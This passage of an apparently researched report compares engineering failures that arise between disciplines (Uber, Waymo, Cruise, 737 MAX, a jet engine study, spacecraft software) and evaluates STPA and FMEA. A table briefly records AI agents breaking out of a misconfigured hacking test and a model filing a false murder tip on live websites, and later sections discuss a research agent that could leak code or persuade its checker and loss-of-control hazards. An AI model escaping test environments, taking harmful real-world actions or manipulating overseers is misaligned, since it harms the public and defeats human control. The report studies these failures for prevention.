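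| Waymo and school buses | Prediction, driving rules, remote assistance | Clearing the way would not conflict with waiting for a bus | Nothing broke, but the software ranked two rules wrongly | Waymo's monitoring on the road | No, illegal passes continued |
| Waymo and roadworks | Sign recognition, hazard ranking, road closures | The software gave closed lanes enough weight | Nothing broke, but cars missed closure signs | Cars drove into work zones | No, cars entered closed lanes again |
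| Waymo in the power cut | Driving software, remote staffing, emergency services | Cars would need help at unrelated moments | No | Blocked streets | Partly, but crowds and floods later stranded cars |
| AI agents in hacking tests | Test design, network set-up, model training | The test machines were offline | Yes, a misconfigured network | A search of old transcripts | Too early to tell |
| AI agents on live websites | Test design, model training, monitoring | The model would do nothing harmful on a real site | None reported | A review months later | Too early to tell |

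In every row, people in one field relied on something that people in another field controlled. Otherwise the incidents differ a good deal. Only the 737 MAX had a faulty physical part, while Waymo's cars did what their designers intended during the power cut. In the other robotaxi incidents, the software ran as written but worked from a wrong map label, a missed sign or a bad ranking of rules.

People may not have missed all of these failures. Cruise may have known of the risk and accepted it, and Boeing had design instructions that would have helped but didn't follow them. The false murder tip may also have a simple explanation, since somebody let a model fill in forms on live websites.

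Several of the first fixes addressed only part of the problem, so the same harm could still happen in another way. For example, Waymo corrected its ranking of rules, but a remote assistant's wrong answer could still send a car past a school bus.

### Work divided by discipline

Large projects must divide the work, so it matters how often two teams fail to talk when their parts affect each other. *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) measured this for the PW4098, a large airliner engine made by Pratt & Whitney. Experts on the engine divided it into 54 components and listed 569 interfaces. An interface here means that one component depends on another to work properly, for example because the other holds it in place or passes heat to it. Each component had its own design team. The researchers asked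 the teams whom they had gone to for technical information and compared the answers with the list of interfaces.

| Kind of interface | Number | Teams had no direct contact |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 319 | 150 (47%) |
| Strong | 250 | 70 (28%) |
| All | 569 | 220 (39%) |

Pratt & Whitney had arranged the teams in groups, such as one for the fan and one for the low-pressure turbine. For 52% of the interfaces between groups, the teams involved had no direct contact. Sosa and colleagues had expected teams to make a special effort across groups when the interface was strong, but found no statistical support for this. In later interviews, engineers said they had mistaken many strong interfaces with other groups for weak ones.

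Most of the gaps did little damage. Missing a weak interface typically reduced performance or durability very slightly. But two gaps at strong interfaces caused major setbacks. One led to excessive loads that badly damaged hardware in an early test, so the company had to redesign components and rebuild its test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical component. Nobody discovered this until the first engines were in service, when it cost far more to fix.

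The 39% overstates the danger somewhat. The PW4098 was a modified version of an older engine, so many interfaces weren't supposed to change. Some teams got their information through a third team rather than directly. The comparison also left out six integration teams, whose job was to make sure the engine worked as a whole. Those teams talked to almost everybody.

Written requirements didn't fully make up for the missing contact. A shared document at Pratt & Whitney set out what each group needed from the others. In two cases, teams followed the document, saw no need to meet, and so missed loads that it didn't list. In 74 other cases, teams talked even though the experts had listed no interface between their components. For instance, a turbine team realised that a planned fan test would send high loads through the engine, and arranged to meet a team working on the fan.

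Two gaps on one engine are too few to show that poor contact between engineers generally leads to defects. Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2010), in *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*, had much more data, from a major carmaker. They mapped how the subsystems of its vehicles depended on one another, and used engineering change orders, the company's records of design work, to reconstruct which engineers had been in contact. They defined a subsystem's "coordination deficit" as the extent to which its technical links exceeded the contact between engineers.

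Subsystems with larger deficits later had more warranty repairs in both 2005 and 2006 model-year vehicles, after the researchers allowed for earlier warranty repairs, the number of parts and several other factors. The effect was modest. By their 2006 estimates, a subsystem whose deficit was one standard deviation larger had about 0.17 more warranty incidents, roughly 4% of the average of 4.5. Poor contact may not explain all of this increase, because a rushed schedule could lead to both too little discussion and bad parts. The finding also may not extend to fatal accidents, which are very different from warranty repairs.

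Hopp told the trade publication Reliable Plant that inadequate communication accounted for roughly 20% of design problems. Managers in the industry had told him that design caused about 40% of quality problems, so communication would account for about 8% of all quality problems. He also said that subsystems of medium complexity had the largest deficits and the most defects. People expect trouble from the most complex subsystems and give them plenty of attention, while the simplest need little coordination. Boeing's MCAS was in a similar middle position, since its Major rating made it a recognised concern but didn't require a fault tree.

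### Assumptions lost between teams

Two teams in regular contact can still fail to mention something that one of them takes for granted. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied errors that engineers found while testing the assembled software of two planetary spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. On Voyager, 87 of the errors were safety-related, and on Galileo, 122 were. Lutz traced each of these from the fault in the program to the human error that caused it, and then to the weakness in working methods that had made the human error likely.

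In about half of these errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software performed a function incorrectly. Others were missing operations, wrong limits, or faulty interactions with the rest of the spacecraft. The faulty interactions came overwhelmingly from miscommunication between teams, often programmers and systems engineers, rather than within them. Programmers lacked documents on how the hardware behaved, or nobody had told them what another component needed from their software.

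Most of the other faults came from misunderstood requirements. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of that kind involved a missing requirement. Testing a program against its specification can't reveal a missing requirement, because the program may meet the specification in full. Less dangerous errors more often arose later, in the design.

The two projects caught these errors before the software was in use, so Lutz's figures don't show how many errors such testing misses. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, point out that spacecraft engineers continue to discover requirements after deployment, so a more careful specification at the start would help but couldn't solve the whole problem. Lutz recommended dividing responsibility for a project while keeping communication about it shared.

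A number can also lose its conditions when it passes from one field to another. Boeing's safety analysts took a four-second reaction time from official guidance but lost the condition that it applied to test pilots.

*Systems Engineering Approach to DfR* (Aalund and Paglioni, 2025) argues that engineers working on current products still tend to analyse hardware, firmware and software separately, and so miss failures that arise only when the three work together. The paper cites MCAS and Cruise's cars among its examples, but gives no data on how many failures the separate analyses miss.

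### Safeguards that relied on each other

Safeguards built by different people can still fail together. When programmers independently wrote versions of a program from the same specification, the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have by chance. A person supervising a machine can also depend on it in ways that are left out of a risk calculation, as happened with an Uber test car in 2018.

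On the night of 18 March, a modified Volvo hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. The car had three possible safeguards: Uber's driving software, a human operator in the driver's seat, and Volvo's own emergency braking. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) gives this account, based mainly on the NTSB's investigation.

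| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 before | The software detects Herzberg, then switches between classing her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" |
| 1.5 before | It classes her as a stationary "other" object and slightly adjusts the car's path |
| 1.2 before | It classes her as a bicycle and registers an emergency, but delays its response for one second in case of a false alarm |
| 0.2 before | The delay ends and an alarm sounds for the operator |
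| 0 | The car hits her at 39 mph |
| 0.7 after | The operator brakes |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it could no longer use her earlier positions to predict her path. Its designers also hadn't programmed it to account for the possibility that a pedestrian in the road, away from a crosswalk, might be trying to cross.

The one-second delay left the car less time to slow down and her less time to move out of its path. If the car had begun braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, 0.3 seconds after it registered the emergency, it would have reached her at about 20 mph. Police calculated that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to get clear.

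Even after the delay, the car didn't brake hard, because Uber had programmed it not to once a crash was imminent and relied on the operator to step in. The operator had been looking down for 34% of the drive, and according to records, her phone was streaming a television show. Volvo's emergency braking would probably have prevented a fatal collision, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving.

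Uber had reasons for at least some of these choices. The delay and the limit on braking reduced sudden stops, which are unpleasant for passengers and can surprise other drivers. Relying on the operator would have been reasonable if she had been watching the road and the car had warned her in time. But people find it hard to stay alert while a machine does the work, a tendency psychologists call automation complacency. The operator was therefore a weaker safeguard than she would have been while driving.

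A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how much the operator's attention matters. Suppose the software fails to respond to one hazard in 1,000, and an attentive operator misses one in 50 of those. Both then fail once in 50,000 hazards. If the operator looks away 34% of the time and misses every hazard while doing so, both fail about once in 2,800 hazards, nearly 18 times as often.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car. According to *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024), the NTSB also listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. The other factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired.

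### Changes assessed only locally

Uber had weakened its safeguards twice in the months before the crash. In October 2017 it reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. In November, according to press reports that Macrae cites, managers set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later engineers removed the car's emergency braking. Keeping either safeguard would have made the loss of the other matter less. It isn't clear whether anyone at Uber assessed the two changes together.

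Boeing's larger MCAS movements and Waymo's new prediction software each made something unsafe that hadn't itself changed.

Sosa and colleagues' engine study helps explain how competent people overlook such effects. Many of the PW4098's interfaces concerned the positions of parts, which were supposed to stay the same as in the older engine. In some places they did, but the forces or heat passing between the parts changed. Designers who checked only that the parts still fitted would have found nothing to discuss. Teams in the same group often noticed these changes anyway, because they dealt with the same colleagues, but teams in different groups had fewer chances to notice them. Lutz also found that changes that seem to affect one team often turn out later to affect others.

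The carmaker's data also suggest that change itself is risky. For 2006 vehicles, a subsystem whose share of new parts was one standard deviation higher had about 0.5 more warranty incidents, or 11% of the average. This was nearly three times the effect of the coordination deficit. New parts may simply be less mature, so the result doesn't prove that anybody assessed them too narrowly.

### Too many combinations to test

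In principle, engineers could find these failures by testing every combination of conditions. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations, but 100 have about 10³⁰, too many for any company to test.

Most software failures occur when relatively few conditions combine. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, found this by counting the conditions needed to trigger each failure in a set of failure records, and studies in other fields had found the same. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, gives an example from 15 years of American medical device recalls. One device failed when its altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and its flow to less than 2.2 litres per minute. A tester who tried each setting separately, with the other at an ordinary value, would have missed the failure.

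According to The Engineer's *NIST updates debugging software*, Kuhn's team at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that two interacting variables trigger between 70% and 95% of software failures, and that practically all failures involve six or fewer. NIST's *Our Research Program* describes later studies of thousands of failure reports, which again found no more than six interacting variables. Kuhn's group did much of this work, so it isn't fully independent confirmation, but the failures came from products as different as medical devices and web browsers.

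This makes testing far more manageable. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial software testing* shows that 13 well-chosen tests can cover every combination of settings for any three of ten on/off conditions. Tests of this kind would have found about 90% of the bugs in four sets of failures that researchers had studied.

Companies with large test programmes still miss combinations of so few conditions, partly because Kuhn and colleagues' conclusion doesn't extend to software whose behaviour depends on complex sequences of events. A list of settings at one moment can't capture such a sequence. Waymo's queue in the power cut took hours to develop, and Cruise's robotaxi moved off because its software had lost track of a pedestrian just before the impact.

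Another reason is that someone has to put the right conditions on the list. Waymo's school bus failure needed only two conditions: a bus with its signals on and a prediction that the waiting car was in the way. A tester can't set that prediction directly, because the software works it out from everything around the car. The tester would have to know which street scenes produce it. NIST's count also covers only conditions in software, not tired operators, busy hotlines or staffing levels, so it doesn't show that six conditions are enough to explain any accident.

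### Warnings that did not reach anyone who could act

Even an untested combination often gives some warning before it does serious harm. To understand what Uber's staff knew beforehand, Macrae analysed 48 documents about the crash: 18 from the NTSB's investigation, seven from Uber and 23 press reports. He labelled every factor that might have contributed, then grouped the labels into 24 patterns under five headings: how the parts of the system were connected, how Uber organised its work, the technology, what people knew, and the company's culture.

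Several of these patterns concern information that Uber had but didn't use. Its test cars regularly met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and the people who trained its operators taught them to watch for this. But the engineers who wrote the software hadn't designed it to predict that pedestrians would cross there.

Press reports add that significant near misses, including one in which a car drove on the pavement, went unreviewed for several days. An experienced manager warned that Uber had too few staff to review incidents from all the cars it was running. A few days before the crash, the manager also recommended sharing details of safety incidents more widely. Operators and other staff had no authority to halt testing, and Uber had no manager dedicated to operational safety, so it wasn't clear who should act on a warning.

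In the other cases, warnings failed to get through at different points. The first Lion Air captain's log entry was incomplete. Cruise had the photographs of the blood trail, but apparently nobody there understood them that night. Waymo already knew that its emergency hotline had failed once, so better reporting alone wouldn't have fixed that problem.

Macrae's account is more useful than blaming the operator alone, because a replacement operator would have faced the same long shifts and late alarm. But it is based on a single crash, and much of the evidence about Uber's culture comes from journalists' conversations with current and former staff. Macrae calls the framework provisional. He didn't compare Uber with a company that had the same weaknesses and no fatal crash, so his study can't show which of the 24 patterns were decisive.

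### Are some accidents unavoidable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that no amount of care can prevent certain accidents, and that two properties make a system prone to them. Its parts interact in complex ways that the people running it can't predict or understand, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part quickly spreads to others and leaves little time to step in.

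*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises the dilemma on which Perrow's argument depends. An organisation can loosen the coupling by letting local staff make their own decisions, but this makes the whole system more complex. It can reduce the complexity by controlling everything from the centre, but this tightens the coupling. Since it can't do both, Perrow concluded that a complex, tightly coupled system will eventually have an accident.

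The 737 MAX crashes fit this description fairly well, because one false reading affected several systems at once and the pilots had little time to work out why. The San Francisco power cut fits it too, since hundreds of cars depended on the same streets and the same assistants. The false murder tip doesn't fit, because Anthropic had 81 days in which nothing was spreading, and any of its staff who had read the transcript would have understood it.

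Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" reply that some organisations do dangerous work for long periods without a major accident. These organisations put safety first, train constantly and keep backups. They escape Perrow's dilemma by centralising their goals and culture while leaving many decisions to the people on the spot.

Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy describe, think the two sides have neglected time. An accident can be inevitable in the long run and still be very unlikely while the system is in use. A plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident each year would eventually have one if it ran forever, but its chance of having one in 30 years is only 0.3%. If the yearly chance is 1 in 50, the 30-year chance is 45%.

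Shrivastava and colleagues also suggest how a reliable organisation can deteriorate. Staff gradually depart from written procedures because the shortcuts save time and nothing goes wrong. Then an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely, and they no longer can. On this view, high-reliability theory describes an organisation that is resisting this drift, and Perrow's theory describes what can happen once it stops resisting.

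System-safety engineers such as Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, have a different objection. They treat safety as a matter of control, and designers can change how complex and tightly coupled a system is, as Boeing did when it redesigned MCAS. Similarly, when Waymo withdrew its cars before a storm, it didn't need to predict every way they might get stuck.

Experience partly supports both sides. McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Safer Complex Systems*, reviewed safety in several industries and found that some had reduced accidents and deaths for long periods. They also warned that systems are becoming complex faster than engineers' methods are improving. Perrow was probably right that no organisation can foresee every interaction. But his argument implies only that some accident will happen eventually, not that any particular accident was unavoidable or that designers can't make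 accidents much rarer.

### Why missed interactions look obvious afterwards

Every incident in the table at the start of this section now seems preventable, partly because its outcome is known. Hindsight bias is the tendency to exaggerate how much people could have foreseen. Appicharla explains that people who know the outcome don't realise how strongly it affects their view of the past, so they blame a disaster on foolishness when the cause was ignorance. Outcome bias is the related error of judging a decision by its result instead of by how good it was at the time.

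The aircraft engine shows how large the effect can be. After the two major setbacks, anyone could see which teams should have talked. Beforehand, a manager with Sosa and colleagues' complete list would have seen 220 interfaces without direct contact, 70 of them strong. Even among the strong ones, about 34 out of every 35 would not have led to a major setback.

One way to guard against hindsight is to rely on what people recorded before the accident. By that test, some of the criticism holds up well. A Boeing test pilot had already taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, and Uber was already training operators to look for pedestrians away from crosswalks. The case against Cruise is more mixed, because its engineers could have foreseen that a crash might leave someone under a car, but not as easily that a raised leg and a wrong map label would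 together set the car moving, which was much harder to predict.

Records from before an accident can mislead too, because investigators search for warnings that match the accident and have little reason to count those that weren't followed by one. If Uber's managers received a hundred alarming messages a year, the one that preceded the crash would have been harder to recognise than it seems now. Macrae's documents don't include a count of such messages.

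Appicharla thinks safety researchers can also worry too much about hindsight bias and neglect other biases. Outcome bias, for instance, can make a bad decision look good when the result is lucky. This may have happened when Waymo's check at dark traffic lights worked during smaller power cuts.

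## Methods for finding interaction failures, and how well they work

The best-known method for finding dangerous interactions before anyone gets hurt is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Other methods extend FMEA to machine-learning components or examine how people and machines interact. STPA's developers say that many comparisons have favoured it over older methods, but in one detailed case study, STPA and FMEA each found hazards that the other missed.

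### The four steps of STPA

STPA is meant for accidents that can happen even when every part works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When a ferry sailed with these cars on board, they disabled themselves even though no part of any car had failed, and the ferries came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

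The Mars Polar Lander was lost in a similar way. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The legs vibrated when they unfolded, as engineers expected, and the sensors briefly signalled a landing. The software then switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface. According to *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), the software lacked a requirement to check that the sensors were still reporting a landing when it cut the engines. The safety assessment, which relied on fault trees and a form of FMEA, missed this gap.

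An STPA analyst looks for such gaps in four steps:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The analyst lists the losses to prevent, such as injury, and the states of the system that would lead to them in the worst conditions. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the engines must not shut down in the air".
2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of what controls what. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. It sends commands, called control actions, to the thing it controls and receives feedback. It also has a process model, meaning whatever it takes to be true about the thing it controls.
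3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each control action, the analyst asks whether it could cause a hazard if the controller left it out, gave it in the wrong situation, gave it at the wrong time, or applied it for too long or too short a time.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst works out why each unsafe action might happen and what would prevent it.

In the lander's case, the unsafe control action was shutting down the engines in the air, and the software did this because its process model was wrong. An analyst could have identified the unsafe action without knowing anything about leg vibration, then asked the leg engineers what might make that model wrong.

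### The delivery robot on a crossing

Suppose the delivery robot from the start of this report finishes each trip on the pavement, driving over pedestrian crossings at 1.5 metres per second. Remote staff watch it over a radio link, and it stops if the link drops. Stopping is a sensible precaution on the pavement, but in the middle of a crossing it leaves the robot standing in front of cars.

The losses are injury and damage. The hazards include "moving with a pedestrian in its path" and "standing in a traffic lane". The control structure has three levels.

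```
Remote operator
    sends:     permission to drive, changes of route
    receives:  video, position
        |
Driving software
    sends:     drive, stop
    receives:  speed, obstacle reports, state of the radio link
        |
Motors and brakes
```

The analyst then puts the four questions to every control action. The answers for "stop" might look like this.

| How "stop" could be unsafe | Example |
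|---|---|
| The software doesn't give it | A pedestrian steps out and the robot keeps going |
| The software gives it in the wrong situation | The link drops on a crossing and the robot stops among cars |
| The software gives it too late | The link drops at the kerb, the software waits two seconds for it to return, and the robot stops 3 metres into the road |
| The software applies it for too long | The link returns, but the robot waits on the crossing for an operator to restart it |

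Thomas sorts the reasons for a hazard into four classes, so that an analyst can see whether any class is empty. The robot might stand still on a crossing for any of these reasons:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller acts unsafely on correct information | The software knows that it is on a crossing, but the stopping rule ignores location |
| The controller's information is wrong or missing | The map marks the crossing as pavement |
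| A safe command doesn't get through properly | The software commands the robot to drive on, but the radio unit has cut power to the motors |
| The robot receives a safe command but doesn't carry it out | A wheel is stuck in a tram rail |

The first row shows a multidisciplinary failure mode, in which nobody has made a mistake within their own field. The radio engineers know where the link drops, the programmers wrote the stopping rule, and the route planners know which roads the robot crosses.

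One solution is to let the robot start a crossing only when the link is steady, and to let it finish if the link then drops. It would then drive without supervision for about seven seconds on a road 10 metres wide. The analyst has to ask the same four questions about this new behaviour, and would find that driving on is unsafe if somebody is in the way, so the obstacle detectors must be able to override it.

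### What an FMEA of the robot would list

An FMEA of the same design might include these rows.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Link drops | Remote staff lose contact | Robot stops |
| Driving software | Doesn't stop when the link drops | Robot drives on unsupervised | Timer cuts power to the motors |
| Antenna cable | Corrodes | Link drops often | Regular inspection |

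The safeguard in the first row is to stop the robot. Stopping has no row of its own because it works as intended, so nothing prompts the analyst to ask where stopping would be dangerous. The timer in the second row also stops the robot wherever it is.

A careful analyst could still write "may stop on a crossing" in the effect column, and one who knew the routes well probably would. FMEA also covers individual parts better, because the corroded cable gets its own row, whereas an STPA analyst might write only "the link drops" and never think about corrosion.

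### Extending FMEA to learned components

One way to make FMEA more useful for AI is to give analysts a better list of ways a function can fail. In *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*, Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) added an eighth category, "early function", to the seven in the car industry's FMEA handbook. They tried the extended list on a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed. Drivers of cars with such features have complained that the system misread signs and braked harshly, or missed signs and left the car speeding.

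The analyst first describes the function by its measurable outputs, before anyone chooses a camera or an algorithm. The sign reader has two outputs, the speed limit and the distance to the point where it begins. The limit is a category because it can take only certain values, while the distance is continuous. This difference affects which failures are possible, since only the distance can be slightly too large. The examples below are illustrative.

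| Failure category | Speed limit | Distance to the sign |
|---|---|---|
| No function | No limit reported | No distance reported |
| Partial | Wrong limit | Distance too short |
| Degraded | Does not apply | Error grows as the camera ages |
| Intermittent | Limit appears and disappears | Distance appears and disappears |
| Unintended | Limit reported where there is no sign | Distance to a sign on another road |
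| Exceeding | Does not apply | Distance too long |
| Delayed | Limit arrives after the sign | Distance arrives too late to slow down |
| Early | Limit takes effect before the sign | Distance arrives before the car can use it |

Next, the analyst records the effect of each failure and marks those that could break the law or hurt someone. The analyst then divides the function between the camera and the AI module, treats failures in either part as possible causes of the function's failures, and plans tests for them. The same eight words apply to both parts, so camera engineers and machine-learning engineers can share one table. Without the word "early", two teams might file the same event under different headings.

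Starting with the whole function can reveal interaction failures that an analysis of each part would miss. The robot that had a detection range of 4 metres in the rain but needed 5 metres to stop had detectors and brakes that met their specifications, so an FMEA of either part would show no failure. This is a partial failure of the function "stop before reaching a pedestrian", but the analyst still has to think of rain to find it. Campean and colleagues demonstrated the list on one example of their own and did not test whether other analysts find more failures with it.

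### Analysing people and machines as a team

Neither form of FMEA has much to offer when a person misunderstands a machine that works. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method for this in five steps:

1. Draw a diagram of the task with one lane for the person and one for the machine. Each lane repeats a cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting.
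2. Mark every arrow that crosses from one lane to the other.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each arrow.
4. Restate each failure in terms of the actual task.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Larwood and colleagues suggest two sets of questions about information passing from machine to person. The first concerns what the person intends to do with the output. People may use it as the designer meant, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. The second concerns the machine's behaviour.

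| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable output? |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? |
| Variability | Does the same input always produce the same output? |
| Stability | Can a small change in the input greatly change the output? |
| Uncertainty | Does the machine allow for unreliable inputs and report its own confidence? |
| Robustness | Does performance fall gradually at the edge of the intended conditions? |

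One example is an invented AI assistant that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. An aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, and the controller can't understand the assistant's recommendation in time. If this happens often, the controller may start ignoring the assistant or, worse, accept its advice without understanding it. Working backwards from this problem, the analysts found two possible causes: unusual data that the assistant handled badly, and recommendations that kept changing in response to tiny changes in the data. One remedy for the second is to make the assistant keep its recommendation until the data have changed by more than a set amount.

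The method would also suit Waymo's school bus incident in Austin, where the car's two-part question is one arrow and the remote assistant's wrong "No" is another. Asking how a person might misread the question could have drawn attention to its wording, and tracing the "No" forward leads directly to a car passing the bus. This is easy to see in hindsight, though, and Larwood and colleagues have not reported a trial of analysts using the method on a real system.

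### Does STPA find more hazards?

STPA has had more testing. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 engineering and computing students into three groups of seven. Every group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees, applying each technique to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-warning system. For each technique, the students had two hours of training and up to two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

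| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The students produced about 36% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA and took 23% longer, so they also produced slightly more per minute. The differences in the share of requirements and in time were statistically significant.

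The experiment can't show whether STPA found different requirements or just more of them. The shares in the first row add up to 100%, so the experiment apparently counted a requirement twice if two techniques produced it. Counting requirements also doesn't measure how much they would improve safety. Each figure averages only three group sessions, and the participants had little experience of safety analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also developed software for STPA, which gave them some stake in the result.

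A later case study is better evidence on whether the methods find different hazards. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, analysed a system that warns a driver of an imminent collision and then brakes. One researcher found 22 hazards using STPA, and another, who hadn't seen those results, found 21 using FMEA.

Sulaman and colleagues counted 13 hazards as common to both lists, nine as unique to STPA and eight as unique to FMEA. Their item-by-item matching gives a slightly different split, because two STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA entries. On that basis there were 30 distinct hazards:

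| Found by | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Both | 11 |
| STPA only | 11 |
| FMEA only | 8 |

Either method alone would have missed many of the hazards. STPA gave more detailed causes, such as delayed messages between components. Two of the hazards that only STPA found involved interactions between components, while none of FMEA's did. Component failures made up a larger share of the hazards that only FMEA found. Neither analyst found any hazard from human error, possibly because the driver had little part in the system they studied. The study did not report how long each analysis took. One analyst had five years of experience in safety research and the other had 20 years in industry, so some of the difference in results may be due to the analysts and not the methods.

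Leveson and Thomas make much stronger claims for STPA. Their handbook says that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found, plus many more, and was much cheaper. Leveson's *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* says that hundreds of evaluations all favoured STPA, and that those which measured cost found it orders of magnitude cheaper. The two studies above show that these claims don't hold for every comparison, since FMEA found eight hazards that STPA missed and the students needed more time for STPA. STPA could still be cheaper for an airliner, because an FMEA grows with the number of parts, and a two-hour exercise on train doors wouldn't show this. But Leveson gives no figures that would let a reader check.

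Some of the favourable comparisons are also less demanding than they sound. In 2014 Leveson and colleagues repeated an aviation guideline's example analysis of an aircraft's wheel brakes and found hazards that the original had left out. One contributor to *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, agreed that the industry needs better methods but was wary of generalising from a single example.

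More recent work also suggests using methods together. *A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method* had two independent teams analyse a planned autonomous ship. One team used an extended form of STPA, and the other used a method that looks for uncontrolled flows of information and energy. The researchers compared the teams' completeness and effort, then proposed combining the methods. For the delivery robot, the company could use STPA while the design is easy to change, and FMEA once engineers have chosen the parts.

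### STPA for machine learning and frontier models

Machine learning complicates some of these steps. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three systems: a simple statistical model that warns doctors of blood infections in premature babies, a learning program that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the four steps still worked but needed adapting.

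Rismani and colleagues had to reinterpret the first step substantially. They counted losses beyond injury and damage, such as loss of privacy or creativity. They also drew the system's boundaries around how people develop and use a model, instead of around the model itself.

The control structure also had to change, because an AI system's role can vary. The infection warning is advice if doctors may ignore it, but if a hospital requires them to act on it, the program in effect controls the doctors. A diagram that shows the program only as an adviser would leave out hazards that arise when doctors must act on its warnings.

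Open-ended uses were also a problem because nobody can list everything people might do with an image generator. Rismani and colleagues therefore limited one analysis to making and publishing a particular storyboard. They also added a kind of loss scenario that conventional STPA doesn't usually cover, in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what the system can do without a matching change in the safeguards. Waymo's school bus failures after a software release fit this description.

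The analyses required a lot of contact with developers, including monthly meetings over eight months for the insulin system, and eight interviews and a 15-person workshop for the image generators. Rismani and colleagues did not apply another method to the same systems, so their study shows that STPA can be used on AI but not that it finds more than the alternatives.

Developers of frontier models have mainly used informal methods to identify hazards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. He applied STPA to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak confidential code.

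Some of the weaknesses Mylius identified were technical, such as a reset that nobody checks. Others concerned people and management. Security staff might lack the authority to shut down the agent when research managers object, and a person checking its work might be open to persuasion. Testing the model alone would reveal neither problem. The comparison was easy, though, because he started from a published sketch of a safety case that was not meant to be exhaustive.

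*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used STPA to examine how people could lose control of a frontier model, and identified eight hazards. One resulting constraint is that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities, which is sensible but currently hard to verify. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5, it couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities, so no one could have confirmed that the safeguards met this constraint.

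Other researchers are trying to turn constraints into rules that software can enforce. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to find an agent's hazards and then controlling where information can flow. For example, once an agent has read a confidential file, a separate program could stop it from sending email outside the company. The protection wouldn't depend on the agent's judgement, but it would cover only the hazards the analysts had found. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the steps of STPA for systems that learn by trial and error, because their control rules are learned by a neural network, not written by an engineer.

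### Language models as analysts

STPA produces long tables that are tedious to fill in. For a diagram with 30 control actions, an analyst has to answer 120 questions before looking for causes. Mylius argues that dividing the work into small, traceable tasks makes it easier to give some of them to language models, though he cites a 2025 review that considered this use experimental until more research had tested it.

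By 2026 researchers were studying the risks of using language models for hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA. Such a tool might, for example, fail to log its calls to the model, or somebody might tamper with the system description it works from. Either could leave an engineer with a convincing table and no way to tell where its contents came from. *SAFARI* (2026) provides an industrial benchmark for hazard analysis and risk assessment assisted by language models, which should make the models easier to compare.

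A model can probably help most by suggesting rows that a tired analyst would skip. Missing rows are the bigger danger because a reviewer can correct a bad entry but may not notice an absent one. Using the same model to help write the robot's stopping rule and then analyse it could also create a common cause failure, since the model might overlook crossings both times.

### Objections to STPA

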